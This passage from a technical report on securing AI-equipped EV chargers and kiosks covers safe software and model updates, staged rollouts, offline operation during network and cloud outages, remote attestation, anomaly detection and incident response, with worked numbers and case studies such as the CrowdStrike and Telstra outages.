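Rollback protection also hinders legitimate repairs. A charger trying out a new version must be able to return to the old one, so it should raise its stored minimum version number only after the new version has confirmed that it works. Even then, an operator may discover a fault a week later and want to go back to the old version, which the charger would now reject.

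A security number separate from the version number lets operators return to an earlier version unless it lacks a serious security fix. If versions 7.1 and 7.2 both have security number 3, the operator can move between them freely. Version 7.3 closes a serious hole and has number 4, so a charger that has confirmed 7.3 will refuse 7.2. If 7.3 turns out to have a fault, the manufacturer has to release 7.4, which keeps the security fix and repairs the fault. Uptane allows the same arrangement by leaving a release counter unchanged between two versions.

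### A faulty update from the right sender

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which watches Windows computers for attacks. Machines crashed and restarted in a loop. Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected devices, under one percent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. A signature check couldn't have prevented this, because the file came from CrowdStrike.

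The file in CrowdStrike's faulty update contained detection rules, not program code. One rule referred to a 21st input value, but the program that read the rules expected only 20, according to the company's explanation quoted in SecurityWeek. The program tried to read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* adds that such rule files hadn't gone through the same tests and reviews as software updates. About 99 percent of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

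Afterwards CrowdStrike added automated tests, further deployment stages and acceptance checks for rule files, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes a partner programme that requires security vendors to release updates gradually and practise responding to incidents. Microsoft has also developed a way to remotely repair computers that can't start, and is moving security products out of the kernel, the core of Windows, where a crash brings down the whole machine. That move was initially optional for vendors, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Boosts Device Security* reports that CISA, the FBI and Australia's cybersecurity agency published joint guidance on safe deployment.

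Chargers and kiosks also receive files that people rarely think of as software, such as tariffs, lists of blocked cards, menus and instructions for the assistant. Operators change these far more often than firmware and are likely to test them less. If the files are stored outside the two software partitions, a malformed tariff that crashes the new version will also crash the old one, so returning to the old partition will not fix the problem. The device should keep the last working copy of these files and restore it together with the software.

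### How large the first group should be

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from a fault that testing missed. The first group has to be large enough to reveal it. If an update breaks a fraction p of devices, independently of one another, the probability that a group of n shows at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a fault affects 1 percent of chargers, a group of 100 has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of including at least one affected charger, and a group of 300 has a 95 percent chance. If a fault affects a fraction p of chargers, the group needed for a 95 percent chance is roughly 3 divided by p. For a fault that affects one charger in a thousand, that is about 3,000 chargers, more than half of the example fleet.

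This assumes that the update causes every failure, but outdoor machines also fail for other reasons. Suppose 0.5 percent of chargers break down during an ordinary test week. A group of 300 would then average 1.5 failures without an update and 4.5 with the faulty one. If the operator stops the release at five failures, it will stop a good update about 2 percent of the time but catch the faulty one less than half the time. In a group of 1,500, the averages are 7.5 and 22.5. Stopping at 15 failures would then stop a good update about 1 percent of the time and catch the faulty one 96 percent of the time.

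For the example fleet, sensible stages might therefore be 20 chargers at the manufacturer's and operator's own sites, then 300, then 1,500, then the rest. The group of 300 should cover every board revision and mobile carrier, since a fault may affect only one of them. It should include only one charger from each site, so that drivers can use the one next to it.

A slow release is also risky when the update fixes a security flaw. Uptane's list of attackers' goals includes comparing two versions to find the flaw that the newer one fixes. The first group's update helps attackers do this while most of the fleet is still vulnerable. Encrypting the update makes the comparison harder. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the operator can shorten each stage from a week to a few hours, but skipping the stages would risk repeating CrowdStrike's mistake.

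### Why a new model needs different tests

A new version of an ordinary program usually changes only the behaviour its developers meant to change and any they accidentally broke. Retraining a model adjusts many or all of its weights at once, so its answers can change on any input, and nobody can find the cause by reading the code. An updated model can therefore perform worse for some users even if its file is genuine, loads correctly and passes the trial start.

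An update can improve a system's average accuracy while making it worse for some users. Suppose a new speech recogniser understands 96 percent of requests instead of 95. For the 5 percent of drivers who have a regional accent, the rate has fallen from 92 to 84 percent, which doubles their errors. The overall figure still rises because the rate for everybody else has improved from 95.2 to 96.6 percent.

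A regression test set is a fixed collection of inputs with known correct answers, run on every new version before release. Testers should report results separately for each group and count the inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Each group needs enough examples to distinguish a real decline from chance. If an update doubled the error rate for a regional accent from 8% to 16%, errors on 50 recordings would rise from about four to eight, which could be chance. On 500 recordings they would rise from about 40 to 80, which is very unlikely to be chance.

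The manufacturer should add to the test set every failure reported from the field and the hostile inputs from earlier attacks, such as printed patterns and planted notes. The model must handle some items correctly every time, for example a driver saying that the cable is smoking. The test should also run on the charger's own processor, because compressing a model to fit a small chip can change its answers.

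Test sets become outdated and cover only situations that somebody thought of. In shadow running, the new model processes live input alongside the old one, but the device acts only on the old model's answers. Suppose 300 chargers run two versions of the parking model for a week. If each charger sees ten cars a day, this produces 21,000 pairs of decisions. If the versions disagree on one percent, staff have 210 pictures to review, which is a morning's work. This comparison misses pictures on which both versions make the same mistake, and the operator needs a lawful reason to keep any pictures.

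Shadow running suits a camera better than an assistant. It can record the new assistant's first reply but not the rest of the conversation, which depends on how the driver would have responded. Similarly, the operator can check that a new load scheduler's limits would add up to no more than 300 kilowatts, but not how the cars would react to them. If a charger lacks the memory for two language models, the operator has to test the new one on its own servers.

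After that, the operator can release the new model in the same stages as firmware, but the warning signs are different because a worse model rarely crashes. Instead, drivers repeat themselves to the assistant, give up or call the operator's staff more often, and the parking camera disagrees more often with the cable sensor. The operator should compare these rates with those of chargers still running the old model in the same week, since a cold spell or a holiday also changes them.

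The model also has to match the software around it. A new speech recogniser may need the sound prepared differently, and the assistant's instructions may suit only the old language model. The manufacturer should sign these parts as one set, which the charger installs or rolls back as a whole. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends alerts when a model's version or hash changes, which would also reveal a charger with a mismatched set.

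### How current the devices are in practice

Nobody seems to have published figures on what share of chargers or kiosks runs current software. The nearest evidence is indirect. For example, Szakály and colleagues found decade-old modem firmware in most of the fast chargers they surveyed. *Wicked Problem, Parsimonious Solution* (Sheppard, Wadhams et al., 2025) notes that the old OCPP 1.6 is more common in public chargers than its successors, and lists unsigned firmware among the known hazards.

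Some remote updates have worked better. Synacktiv credits Tesla's automatic updates with reaching most connected chargers quickly, and XCharge says its fix reached every affected unit. Both companies sell complete chargers and can send out the firmware themselves. Fixes for bought-in parts, such as the Phoenix Contact controller, take longer. There is even less evidence on kiosks.

Sheppard and colleagues want manufacturers to find more flaws before release. They propose hierarchical software quality assurance, which starts with automatic tools that examine code without running it. A model combines the tools' findings into scores for broader qualities such as integrity or maintainability, and then into an overall score. Developers can trace a poor score to a single flaw, and managers can compare scores between releases. The qualities come from general software standards, US guidance on buying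 chargers, and security standards for vehicles, industrial control and power equipment.

Running such a model before each signing could stop a release that scores worse than the last one. One of the tools looks for known vulnerabilities in compiled code, so an operator could use it on firmware without having the source code. But a combined score can hide one severe flaw, as CharIN's averages do. Tools of this kind would also probably have missed Tesla's second rollback flaw, which came from the order of steps that were each reasonable on their own. Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that few tools exist specifically for charger software, so they use general ones. They argue for the method but don't yet report scores for any real charger.

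## Operating without a network, a cloud service or a supplier

A charger needs a working connection to receive updates and most of the other services it depends on. When the link fails, the charger can't get payments approved by a bank or the operator's platform, and its list of cancelled cards goes out of date. An assistant that runs on a remote server stops answering. The operator no longer receives telemetry, the fault reports and readings the charger normally sends. The power electronics work without any of this, so whether drivers can still charge depends on what the manufacturer and operator decided beforehand.

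### Outages that reached public chargers

On 8 July 2026 a technician in Melbourne was replacing a backup power feed for a time server at Telstra, Australia's largest mobile network. The server restarted at 3:38 a.m. and reported the year as 2006. According to Hackaday's *Australia's Nationwide Phone Outage Was An Embarrassing Failure* (2026), other equipment picked up the wrong date and used it to sign certificates, which the rest of the network rejected as 20 years out of date. The outage affected 8.8 million people. Telstra isolated the server at 7:11 a.m. but did not clear the timing faults until 4 p.m.

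*Nationwide Telstra outage leaves EV owners stranded* (Ash, 2026) reports that a Telstra outage disrupted or disabled most of the more than 2,200 plugs on Chargefox, Australia's largest charging network, during the morning peak. Charging apps failed on phones that used Telstra, and some card terminals failed too, so a driver could lose every way of paying. Tesla's chargers and some networks on other carriers kept working. Information Age's *Telstra suffers major mobile outage* adds that hundreds of traffic signals in South Australia went offline.

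A modem that can switch to a second carrier would probably have kept many of the Chargefox plugs online. But a backup can share a weakness with the system it replaces. Regional trains in Victoria stopped because the outage knocked out their radio and also interfered with the radio's backup, according to the Premier of Victoria's *Victoria Expects More Than Compensation From Telstra* (2026).

Cloud failures have a similar effect. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in the automation that maintains internet address records disrupted Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia for about 14 and a half hours (AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*). *Service Degradation* (2025), an incident log from the charging company Lynkwell, records trouble with its app, its management portals and its communication with stations. Lynkwell warned that drivers might have difficulty starting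 sessions. It doesn't name its cloud provider, but its trouble began within minutes of Amazon's. Kothari's Tesla app also failed that day, though Kothari could not establish whether Amazon was the cause (*Elon Musk Mocked The AWS Outage. Then My Tesla App Stopped Working*, 2025).

In an earlier and much longer failure, in June 2024, a fault in Telstra's cloud storage cut off more than 30,000 devices, including many Chargefox stations, for over 80 hours. zecar, an Australian electric-car site, reported that the owners of Western Australia's public fast chargers had set them to provide free electricity during long disruptions. This is sensible on a remote highway, where the next charger may be out of range.

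### When somebody cuts the link on purpose

An attacker can also disconnect a charger by cutting a cable or jamming the modem with radio noise, and the charger can't distinguish this from an ordinary outage. BfV's *Sicherheitshinweis für die Wirtschaft* (2026), a warning from Germany's domestic intelligence service, describes a January 2026 arson attack on a cable bridge in Berlin. The attack wasn't aimed at chargers, but it left 45,000 households without power for days and impaired mobile phone service.

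A thief would jam a charger to take advantage of the weaker rules that apply offline. If the example charger gave free electricity whenever it lost its signal, one jammer could make charging free across a whole site, and four chargers at full power would give away 300 kilowatt-hours an hour. An operator that wants free charging in emergencies can make the chargers wait, say, six hours before they switch to it, because few thieves will guard a jammer that long for €25 worth of electricity.

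Apart from this exception, losing the connection should only reduce a device's permissions. An offline charger should not join an unfamiliar wireless network, as some of Flock's cameras would, and it should not accept an unencrypted connection or open a maintenance login. Otherwise an attacker could jam the connection as a first step towards taking over the charger.

### Charging on credit

Most operators don't want to provide free power, but they can let known drivers charge while the charger is offline and bill them later. The charger can store approvals from earlier sessions (cached authorisations) or receive a list of valid cards in advance. OCPP supports both.

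The two methods fail differently. The mobile network Optus went down across Australia on 8 November 2023, from about 4 a.m. to 6 p.m. *Optus outage hits Australian electric car chargers* (Credentino, 2023) reported that during the outage, drivers could use an Evie Networks card only at sites where they had used it before. A cache would behave this way, and it helps regular customers more than travellers, who need the charger most. A complete list helps both, but a card that the operator has cancelled since the last download will still work at every offline charger, as will a copy of one of the easily copied cards that Bayern Innovativ lists.

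The fraud is usually worth risking. Suppose the example operator buys electricity at €0.25 per kilowatt-hour and sells it at €0.40. Turning away an honest driver loses €0.15 per kilowatt-hour, and serving a thief loses €0.25. If a fraction p of drivers don't pay, the average result per kilowatt-hour is

0.15 × (1 − p) − 0.25 × p = 0.15 − 0.40p,

which is positive as long as p is below 37.5 percent. If the whole fleet were offline for a day, each session stopped at 25 kilowatt-hours and 2 percent of the 50,000 drivers never paid, the operator would lose €6,250 on them and earn €183,750 from the rest.

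That sum assumes the outage is accidental. If someone jams a charger's connection, nearly every customer there may be a thief, so the cap on each session matters more than the average. The four chargers at a site should also share a record of the cards they have served, or a thief could use one copied card at all four.

Bank cards need the payment company's agreement. Some terminals can store a payment and submit it later, but the operator usually bears the loss if the bank then refuses it.

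### Clocks, certificates and stored records

The Telstra server's date went back to 2006 because GPS satellites broadcast the date as a week number that returns to zero every 1,024 weeks (19.6 years), and an old receiver can mistake one cycle for another. Telstra had received reminders to patch the part in 2020 and 2022. Its chief executive later admitted that the company hadn't treated network timing as a critical capability, according to CNA's *Telstra CEO says external review finds network timing system caused July outage*.

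If a charger's clock battery is dead and the power fails, its clock may restart years in the past. Every certificate then appears not yet valid, so the charger won't connect to the platform that could correct its clock.

To prevent this, the charger can save the time every hour and resume from the saved value. It should also reject any date earlier than the day the manufacturer signed its firmware, which would exclude 2006 for any recent device. An attacker could also set the clock ten years ahead, making every valid certificate look expired. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by a second or two a day, so the error should be about a minute even after a month offline. A much larger correction is suspicious, and the charger should accept it only if two independent sources agree.

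A charger's certificates can also expire while it is offline. If they last 90 days and the charger renews them after 60, it can be offline for 30 days without them expiring. After that, it needs another way to reconnect, such as a long-lived key in its security chip that can be used only to request a new certificate.

AI models become outdated gradually after their updates stop. The parking camera will keep working, but it will become less reliable as new kinds of cars appear and attackers develop new methods. The example charger can reasonably switch off its assistant after 30 days without contact, because drivers can do without it. The scheduler has to keep running, but the separate power controller limits the harm the scheduler can do.

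The charger should also keep its records until it can send them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends signing logs and storing them on the device to send later. Ten 25-minute sessions a day, with a 200-byte meter reading every ten seconds, produce 300 kilobytes of data, or about 9 megabytes a month, which any charger can hold. Numbering the entries consecutively makes deletions visible. Billing records need their own space, so that an attacker can't push them out by filling the log with failed logins.

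Many devices reconnecting at once can overload a service. After Amazon repaired its original fault in October 2025, so many servers tried to register again that requests expired before the system could finish them, and the queue grew. Engineers had to restrict incoming work and restart machines (AWS). If chargers wait a random time of up to ten minutes before reconnecting, as they do before carrying out fleet-wide commands, the operator's platform has to handle only about eight of the 5,000 chargers a second.

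### What each function does offline

The table gives a setting for each function of the example charger. An operator can check the settings by disconnecting one charger's modem for a day.

| Function | Offline behaviour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Session in progress | Continue fully | The platform has already approved the payment |
| New session with a charging card | Continue with limits: 25 kWh, once per card | The cap keeps each loss to €6.25 and still gets most cars to another charger |
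| New session with a bank card | The same limits if the payment company allows delayed approval, otherwise stop | The operator bears the loss if the bank refuses |
| New session through the app | Stop | The platform's approval can't reach the charger |
| Load scheduler | Continue within 300 kW; 75 kW each, the site's safe state, if the chargers lose contact with one another | The scheduler runs on site, and an equal split needs no messages |
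| Assistant | Continue with limits: last signed tariff, no transfer to staff | The model is local but the telephone line isn't |
| Parking detection | Stop | Nobody can review a disputed case |
| Remote commands and updates | Stop, with no alternative network | A cut link must not open another route |
| Billing records and security logs | Continue fully | The operator needs them afterwards |
| Emergency stop, current and temperature limits | Continue fully | They never used the network |

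### Safety that does not rest on the AI

The last row of the table doesn't depend on any model either. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published joint guidance with seven other agencies on using AI in operational technology. They wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent false information.

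The nine agencies are more relaxed about small predictive models. They say such models already balance loads in some local controllers, and even maintain a known safe state. They also want operators to limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to make sure that the system can revert to ordinary automation or manual control. These wishes are hard to satisfy together at an unattended charging site because nobody is there to approve each new power limit, so a fixed limit that the scheduler can't change has to replace human approval.

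The Canadian advice of July 2026 recommends a fallback that is independent of the AI and uses hardware that goes to a safe position by default, such as a valve that a spring closes. It also recommends that operators test shutdown controls regularly. In a charger, the equivalent of the valve is the contactor, a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed. If the emergency stop cuts the current to the magnet directly, a spring opens the switch whatever the software is doing.

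According to heise online, Germany's BSI found that whether an attack overheats or breaks a component depends crucially on whether the component protects itself against excessive voltage and current. The car that probably disconnected its own battery during the radio attack on the charging cable had such protection.

Such a cut-off prevents injury but can't keep the charger in service. An attacker who trips it repeatedly will still leave drivers without power.

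### When the supplier closes

A supplier's closure, unlike an outage, is permanent. On 2 October 2024 Enel X Way, which belongs to the Italian energy company Enel, announced that its North American business would close on 11 October. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a record from the US road-safety regulator, estimates the number of the company's JuiceBox home chargers at 180,000. George (2024) reported in *Enel X Way JuiceBox Charger Customers Are Cut Off* that the connected services stopped on the day of the announcement. The chargers could still charge cars, but their owners lost the app that scheduled and monitored charging. Commercial stations were affected more severely, since the company said they would lose functionality without its software.

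The difference probably arises because a home charger can start when someone plugs in a car, while a commercial station usually waits for a platform to approve and bill the session.

The closure also left it unclear who would repair the devices. The day after the announcement, the regulator opened an investigation into reports of overheating JuiceBoxes. It asked the company for information on 21 October and had a complete answer on 24 January. It found no clear trend and closed the case without action. If it had found a software fault, it is hard to see who would have sent out the fix. Abandoned devices may also keep connecting to their old supplier's domain name. If the registration lapses and a stranger buys the name, only a proper certificate check stops the devices from accepting the new owner's commands.

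The open protocol OCPP made it possible for another company to take over some customers' chargers. ChargeLab, whose platform uses OCPP and works with more than 100 charger models, had begun testing Enel X Way's chargers after early warnings of the closure, and it offered to take over the commercial sites. ChargeLab stood to gain business, and it complained that site owners had only ten days' notice. Even with OCPP, someone must be able to give each charger the new platform's address and new keys, and prove to the charger that they are authorized to do so.

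A contract could have required longer notice and a handover of these settings, but such a promise is of little use once the supplier is insolvent. Clauses that the supplier fulfils in advance are more useful. The supplier can give the operator the administrator credentials at delivery, and deposit with an independent third party the source code and a way to replace the signing keys, to be released if the supplier closes. The deposit needs the same protection as the original keys, since a thief could use it to take over the fleet. The nine agencies also advise buyers to ask whether a product can work without continuous access to the vendor's cloud.

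Suppliers may withdraw part of their service more often than they close. SlashGear's *'Offline And Unusable'* reports that a driver who checked 29 publicly funded fast-charging stations in Nevada at the end of 2025 found seven working. Shell, one of the operators, had stopped supporting other companies' stations that year. The survey relied partly on other drivers' reports and can't establish how many of the 22 failures resulted from Shell's decision.

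Before buying 5,000 chargers, the example operator could ask the manufacturer to move one unit to a competitor's platform and back. If each move takes a technician an hour at the cabinet, moving the whole fleet would take 5,000 hours plus travel, and the operator would know how much notice to demand.

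## Monitoring devices from a distance

An operator soon notices when a charger goes offline, but a charger running altered software can keep sending normal messages. The operator therefore needs evidence the device's software can't forge, and enough other readings to cover what that evidence misses.

### Remote attestation step by step

In remote attestation, a device sends signed evidence of its hardware and the software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the standard account, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2023. It calls the device the attester. A verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. For the example charger, the operator's platform can be both the verifier and the relying party.

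Attestation starts when the charger boots and follows the same chain as secure boot. Each stage hashes the next one before running it, and the resulting hash is called a measurement. Altered software can't suppress its own measurement, because the previous stage has already recorded it. Attestation leaves this record for a remote party to judge, whereas secure boot decides on the device whether to continue.

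The measurements go into registers in a security chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software can't overwrite a register. It can only extend it:

new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement)

The final value depends on all the measurements and their order, so malware that runs later can add to the record but can't restore the value a clean start would have produced.

The verifier then sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The chip signs the register values together with this number, using a key that never leaves the chip. An attacker who replays evidence recorded before the break-in will fail, because the old evidence contains the wrong number. Unlike a signed timestamp, this also works on a charger whose clock is wrong.

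The verifier must also check whose key made the signature. *Peacock* (2026) explains that the permanent key that the manufacturer certifies can't sign this evidence, so the chip creates a second key for the purpose. The verifier must confirm that the second key belongs to the same chip. Otherwise an attacker could sign invented measurements on a laptop.

Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which the manufacturer supplies for each release. During a staged update, the example fleet has two correct sets of reference values at once. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a device that fails the comparison could be given reduced access, taken out of service or flagged for repair.

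A charger contains several computers, and evidence from one does not cover the others. The main computer should collect signed evidence from the power controller and the other boards and pass it on, because otherwise the operator has no evidence about the board that controls the current.

A fresh signature can also cover an old measurement if the charger last started weeks ago. *Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (2026) describes a design in which electricity meters attest whenever they send scheduled data and after every update, and the server blacklists any meter that fails. A charger could follow the same schedule and also restart once a night when no car is connected, which would renew the measurements and clear any code that exists only in memory.

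The evidence can include more than hashes. The IETF's Entity Attestation Token, a standard format for this evidence, has fields for the time since the last start, the number of starts, the location and the state of the debugging ports. Reports like these could have shown Flock Safety's customers that the debugging interface was active before a researcher found it on second-hand cameras. Devices need to encrypt the evidence they send to the verifier, because an attacker could use it to find units with weak firmware.

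The manufacturer could run the verifier, since it already has the reference values. But if the company closed, as Enel X Way did in North America, the checks would stop. An operator should at least have a contractual right to the reference values for every release.

### Including the model

The charger can measure a model file like any other file. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes standard entries for a model's identifier, the hash of its weights and structure, and its training dataset. The example charger would report these separately for its speech recogniser, language model and parking model. A trusted layer beneath the AI software reports the hash, because a compromised assistant could send the hash of a genuine model.

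This is a proposal by individuals, and the February version was due to expire in August 2026. An earlier proposal, the IETF's *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, has already expired. A manufacturer can still report the hash in its own format, but this ties the operator to the manufacturer's software.

Attestation can also protect the model from theft. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer's server that releases the key to an encrypted model only after the device passes attestation. Someone who copies the storage chip or starts the device with other software does not get the key. A stolen but unmodified charger would still pass, so the server must refuse units that the operator has reported missing.

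### What attestation cannot show

A good result means the device loaded the expected files, but not that the files are free of flaws or that nothing has gone wrong since. The overlong messages that threatened the XCharge C6 could have put an attacker's code into memory without changing a file. Messous and colleagues recommend hashing the model's file, not the copy in memory, so their check would also miss flipped bits in the running model.

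Reference values can be wrong from the start. *Towards a Backdoorless Network Architecture Based on Remote Attestation and Backdoor Inspection* (2020) points out that if the software already contained a backdoor when the reference hash was calculated, attestation treats a device with that backdoor as correct. For example, if the hash had been calculated from software that included the altered XZ Utils, attestation would have approved that version on every charger.

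The evidence also doesn't cover anything outside the computer. A parking camera with tape over its lens still passes the check, and so does a card reader with a thief's device glued over its slot. A genuine parking model that performs badly in snow also passes.

### Signals worth collecting

Telemetry has to cover these gaps. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends collecting login events, resource use, connection faults and errors, along with model data such as how often it runs, its confidence scores and its response times. Most signals from the example charger could have either a harmless or a worrying cause, so the operator needs other information to check each one against.

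| Signal | Possible attack | Ordinary cause | Check against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet door opens | Someone is copying the storage | Maintenance | The technicians' schedule |
| Repeated restarts | Attempts to disturb the start-up | Unstable supply | The other chargers at the site |
| Parking model's confidence drops | A covered lens or a printed pattern | Fog or dirt | The cable sensor and neighbouring cameras |
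| Main computer draws more power when idle | A hidden program, such as one that mines cryptocurrency | A new software version | Chargers with the same version |
| More energy delivered than billed | A manipulated session | Records still waiting to be sent | The site's own meter |
| No sessions all day | The charger is turning drivers away | A cut cable or roadworks | That charger's usual trade |

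A fixed rule is enough for the door, because any opening outside a scheduled visit should be investigated. The number of sessions needs a separate baseline for each charger. If drivers arrive independently and a charger averages ten sessions a day, the chance of a day with none is e^−10, or about 0.005 percent. A fleet of 5,000 such chargers would have one empty day every four or five days. A charger that averages three sessions a day has an empty day about 5 percent of the time, so a single threshold for the whole fleet would send the operator too many alarms from quiet sites.

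### Detectors that learn from the signals

A learned detector combines many signals that mean little individually. A classifier learns from labelled examples of normal operation and particular attacks, so it tends to recognise only the attacks it was trained on. An anomaly detector learns from normal data and flags whatever differs, which can include new attacks as well as harmless changes, such as unusual usage on a bank holiday.

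Research on chargers has mostly produced classifiers. Of the 21 studies that Bean and Manias tabulate, ten rely on CICEVSE2024, a dataset recorded in a laboratory with one real charger and one imitation. Bean and Manias criticise the dataset because it is small and has no normal network traffic for the imitation charger. The recorded traffic was also encrypted, so a detector can't learn from it what normal charging commands look like.

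In *A Hybrid Intrusion Detection System for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure*, Joglekar, Eze and colleagues (2026) used this dataset to test intrusion detection from inside the charger. They trained one classifier on 12,499 records of low-level events, such as system calls and processor cache misses, and another on 115,298 readings of the power drawn by the charger's computer. Both sets of data came from the imitation charger, a Raspberry Pi hobby computer.

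The event classifier was right 96.6 percent of the time, but its average F1 score, which counts rare attacks as heavily as common ones, was 85.3 percent. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The classifier identified backdoors and cryptocurrency mining almost perfectly but did poorly on some kinds of network scan. The power classifier was right only 70.3 percent of the time. It did well on mining, which keeps a processor busy, but caught only 2 percent of one type of stealthy scan, which hardly changes power use.

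These scores probably overstate how well the event classifier works, because a random split can put neighbouring moments of one recording into both the training and the test data. Joglekar and colleagues acknowledge that their system recognises only attacks like those in its training data. It also needs 551 measurements per record, too many for a small device, so they suggest running it on the operator's platform. For *Cyber Threat Detection and AI/ML-Driven Response Strategies in Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, Günay, İldem and Şentürk worked with the charger maker Vestel Mobility on models small enough to run on the charger itself, but they give no scores.

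Their network detector had far better results, with 99.99 percent accuracy and no confusion between normal and hostile traffic, but the test included only eight normal records. The full dataset had just 82 among 547,854. Classifying all eight correctly is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 31 percent.

### When customers change their plans

Some attacks look exactly like normal customer behavior. At many slower chargers, drivers enter how much energy they want and when they will leave, and the scheduler spreads the charging over that time. An attacker who alters these requests in many sessions can push the charging into the evening peak. Drivers also change their requests themselves, so a change alone does not prove an attack.

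In August, Chen, Jacob and Zhang (2026) built a test for detecting attacks when drivers also change their charging requests, described in *Benchmarking Cyberattack Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure with User Updates*. They took 1,213 real sessions from the California Institute of Technology, in which drivers had made 51 changes. One driver raised a request from 28.6 to 42.9 kilowatt-hours and moved the departure from 11:47 to 12:09. The researchers added simulated attacks of six types to the normal requests, each in a single and a coordinated version. In the simplest type, an attacker raises the energy request by roughly 4 kilowatt-hours for each hour remaining. With four hours left, that adds about 16 kilowatt-hours, close to the 14.3 the driver added.

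Their best detector has two parts, both trained only on normal data. One learned what ordinary requests look like from their energy, implied power and times. The other learned what ordinary changes look like. This second part's score has a weight of 0.15, so an unusual change raises suspicion and a familiar one can lower it.

In the final test, the detector caught 1,060 of 1,505 attacks, a recall of 70.4 percent. Its precision was 98.9 percent and its F1 score was 0.823, compared with 0.761 for a standard method that used only the request. It accepted all nine genuine changes, but with so few, the true acceptance rate could be as low as 70 percent. It caught 99 percent of coordinated attacks that clearly changed both the energy and the timing. Some other attacks were hard to detect, partly because their changes shrink as departure approaches. With half an hour left, the simplest attack adds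 only about 2 kilowatt-hours.

The attacks were simulated at a fixed strength, and all the sessions came from one campus network. Many fast chargers don't collect a departure time, so the result wouldn't apply to the example fleet without new data. Attackers can also fool learned detectors, which is another reason to keep the fixed limits on power.

### Why most alarms are false

The 98.9 percent precision depends on the test's mix of six attacks for every normal request, whereas attacks are rare in the field. The detector raised false alarms on 12 of the 252 normal requests, or 4.8 percent. If five of the example fleet's 50,000 daily sessions are attacks and each session counts as one request, the detector would raise about 2,400 false alarms a day and catch three or four attacks.

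A much better detector would still have the same problem. Suppose it catches 90 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in only 0.5 percent of normal sessions:

- real alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- false alarms: 49,995 × 0.005 ≈ 250
- share of alarms that are real: 4.5 / 254.5 ≈ 1.8 percent

Checking these alarms takes 42 hours of work a day, at ten minutes per alarm. Visiting every site instead would take over 60 technicians, each covering four sites a day. Staff who find nothing in 98 cases out of 100 will soon stop looking carefully. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent, or one in 11,000 sessions.

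A second, independent check helps more than a slightly better detector. Suppose the site's own meter confirms 90 percent of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 2 percent of the false alarms. That leaves about four real alarms and five false ones a day, which one person can investigate in a morning.

The operator can also count alarms without investigating each one. The count would normally be about 250 a day, give or take about 16, so five attacks would be too few to notice. If someone manipulated 500 sessions at once, the count would jump to about 700. A detector that is nearly useless against a lone thief can therefore still reveal an attack on the fleet, which is more dangerous.

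False alarms are tolerable when responding to them takes little effort. Chen and colleagues use detection to support a decision to confirm, freeze or escalate a change. Asking one driver in 200 to confirm a request is a small burden, but the question has to reach the driver by a route the attacker doesn't control, such as a text message.

### Responding to an alarm

If the evidence of a compromise is confirmed, the response should start at the platform, because a compromised charger may not carry out commands. The platform can stop accepting anything from the charger except logs, and the mobile carrier can block the charger's other connections. The operator then revokes the charger's key so that a copy of it can't be used elsewhere.

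Withdrawing the key disconnects a charger from the platform, but one with the offline settings described earlier would go on serving known cards. The platform should therefore order the charger out of service first. In case the charger ignores the order, the site's separate power controller needs a switch that can cut power to each charger individually.

Cutting the power can destroy evidence, because code held only in memory disappears. If anyone could be hurt, the power must be cut anyway. Otherwise the operator can leave the charger running in isolation until a technician arrives. The technician should photograph the cabinet and connectors before touching anything, then replace the whole main computer and keep the old one, unwiped, for a laboratory. With a hash of the copied storage and a record of who has held the parts, the operator can later show that nobody altered the evidence. The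 incident may also start a legal reporting deadline.

Some steps can't wait for a person, while others are too costly to automate. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to define in advance where a human must approve an action and to write response plans specifically for AI incidents. A plan for the example fleet could look like this:

| Finding | Automatic response | Decision for a person |
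|---|---|---|
| Power exceeds the site's limit | The separate controller enforces the safe state | When to return to normal |
| One charger fails attestation | No new sessions; logs continue | Whether to withdraw its key and send a technician |
| Many chargers fail after an update | The release pauses | Whether the chargers or the reference values are wrong |
| Door opens without a scheduled visit | The key works only for sending logs | Whether to call the site or the police |
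| Detector flags one session | The driver gets a request to confirm | None, unless it happens again |
| Parking camera sees nothing | Parking decisions stop | Whether it can wait for the next visit |

The row about many chargers is meant to keep the operator's own defences from shutting down many chargers at once. If the manufacturer forgot to supply the reference values for a release, all 300 chargers in the first large group would fail attestation together, and a platform that isolated every failing unit would shut them down. An attacker who learned to trigger alarms could cause the same shutdown deliberately. A cap of, say, ten automatic isolations an hour limits the damage, and the person on duty decides whether to isolate more.

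That person should work for the operator, which can see the whole fleet and has to answer to the drivers. The site owner may hold the key to the electrical room, and only the manufacturer may be able to tell whether an unfamiliar file is malicious. Contracts should still let the operator switch off a charger at any hour without asking either of them.

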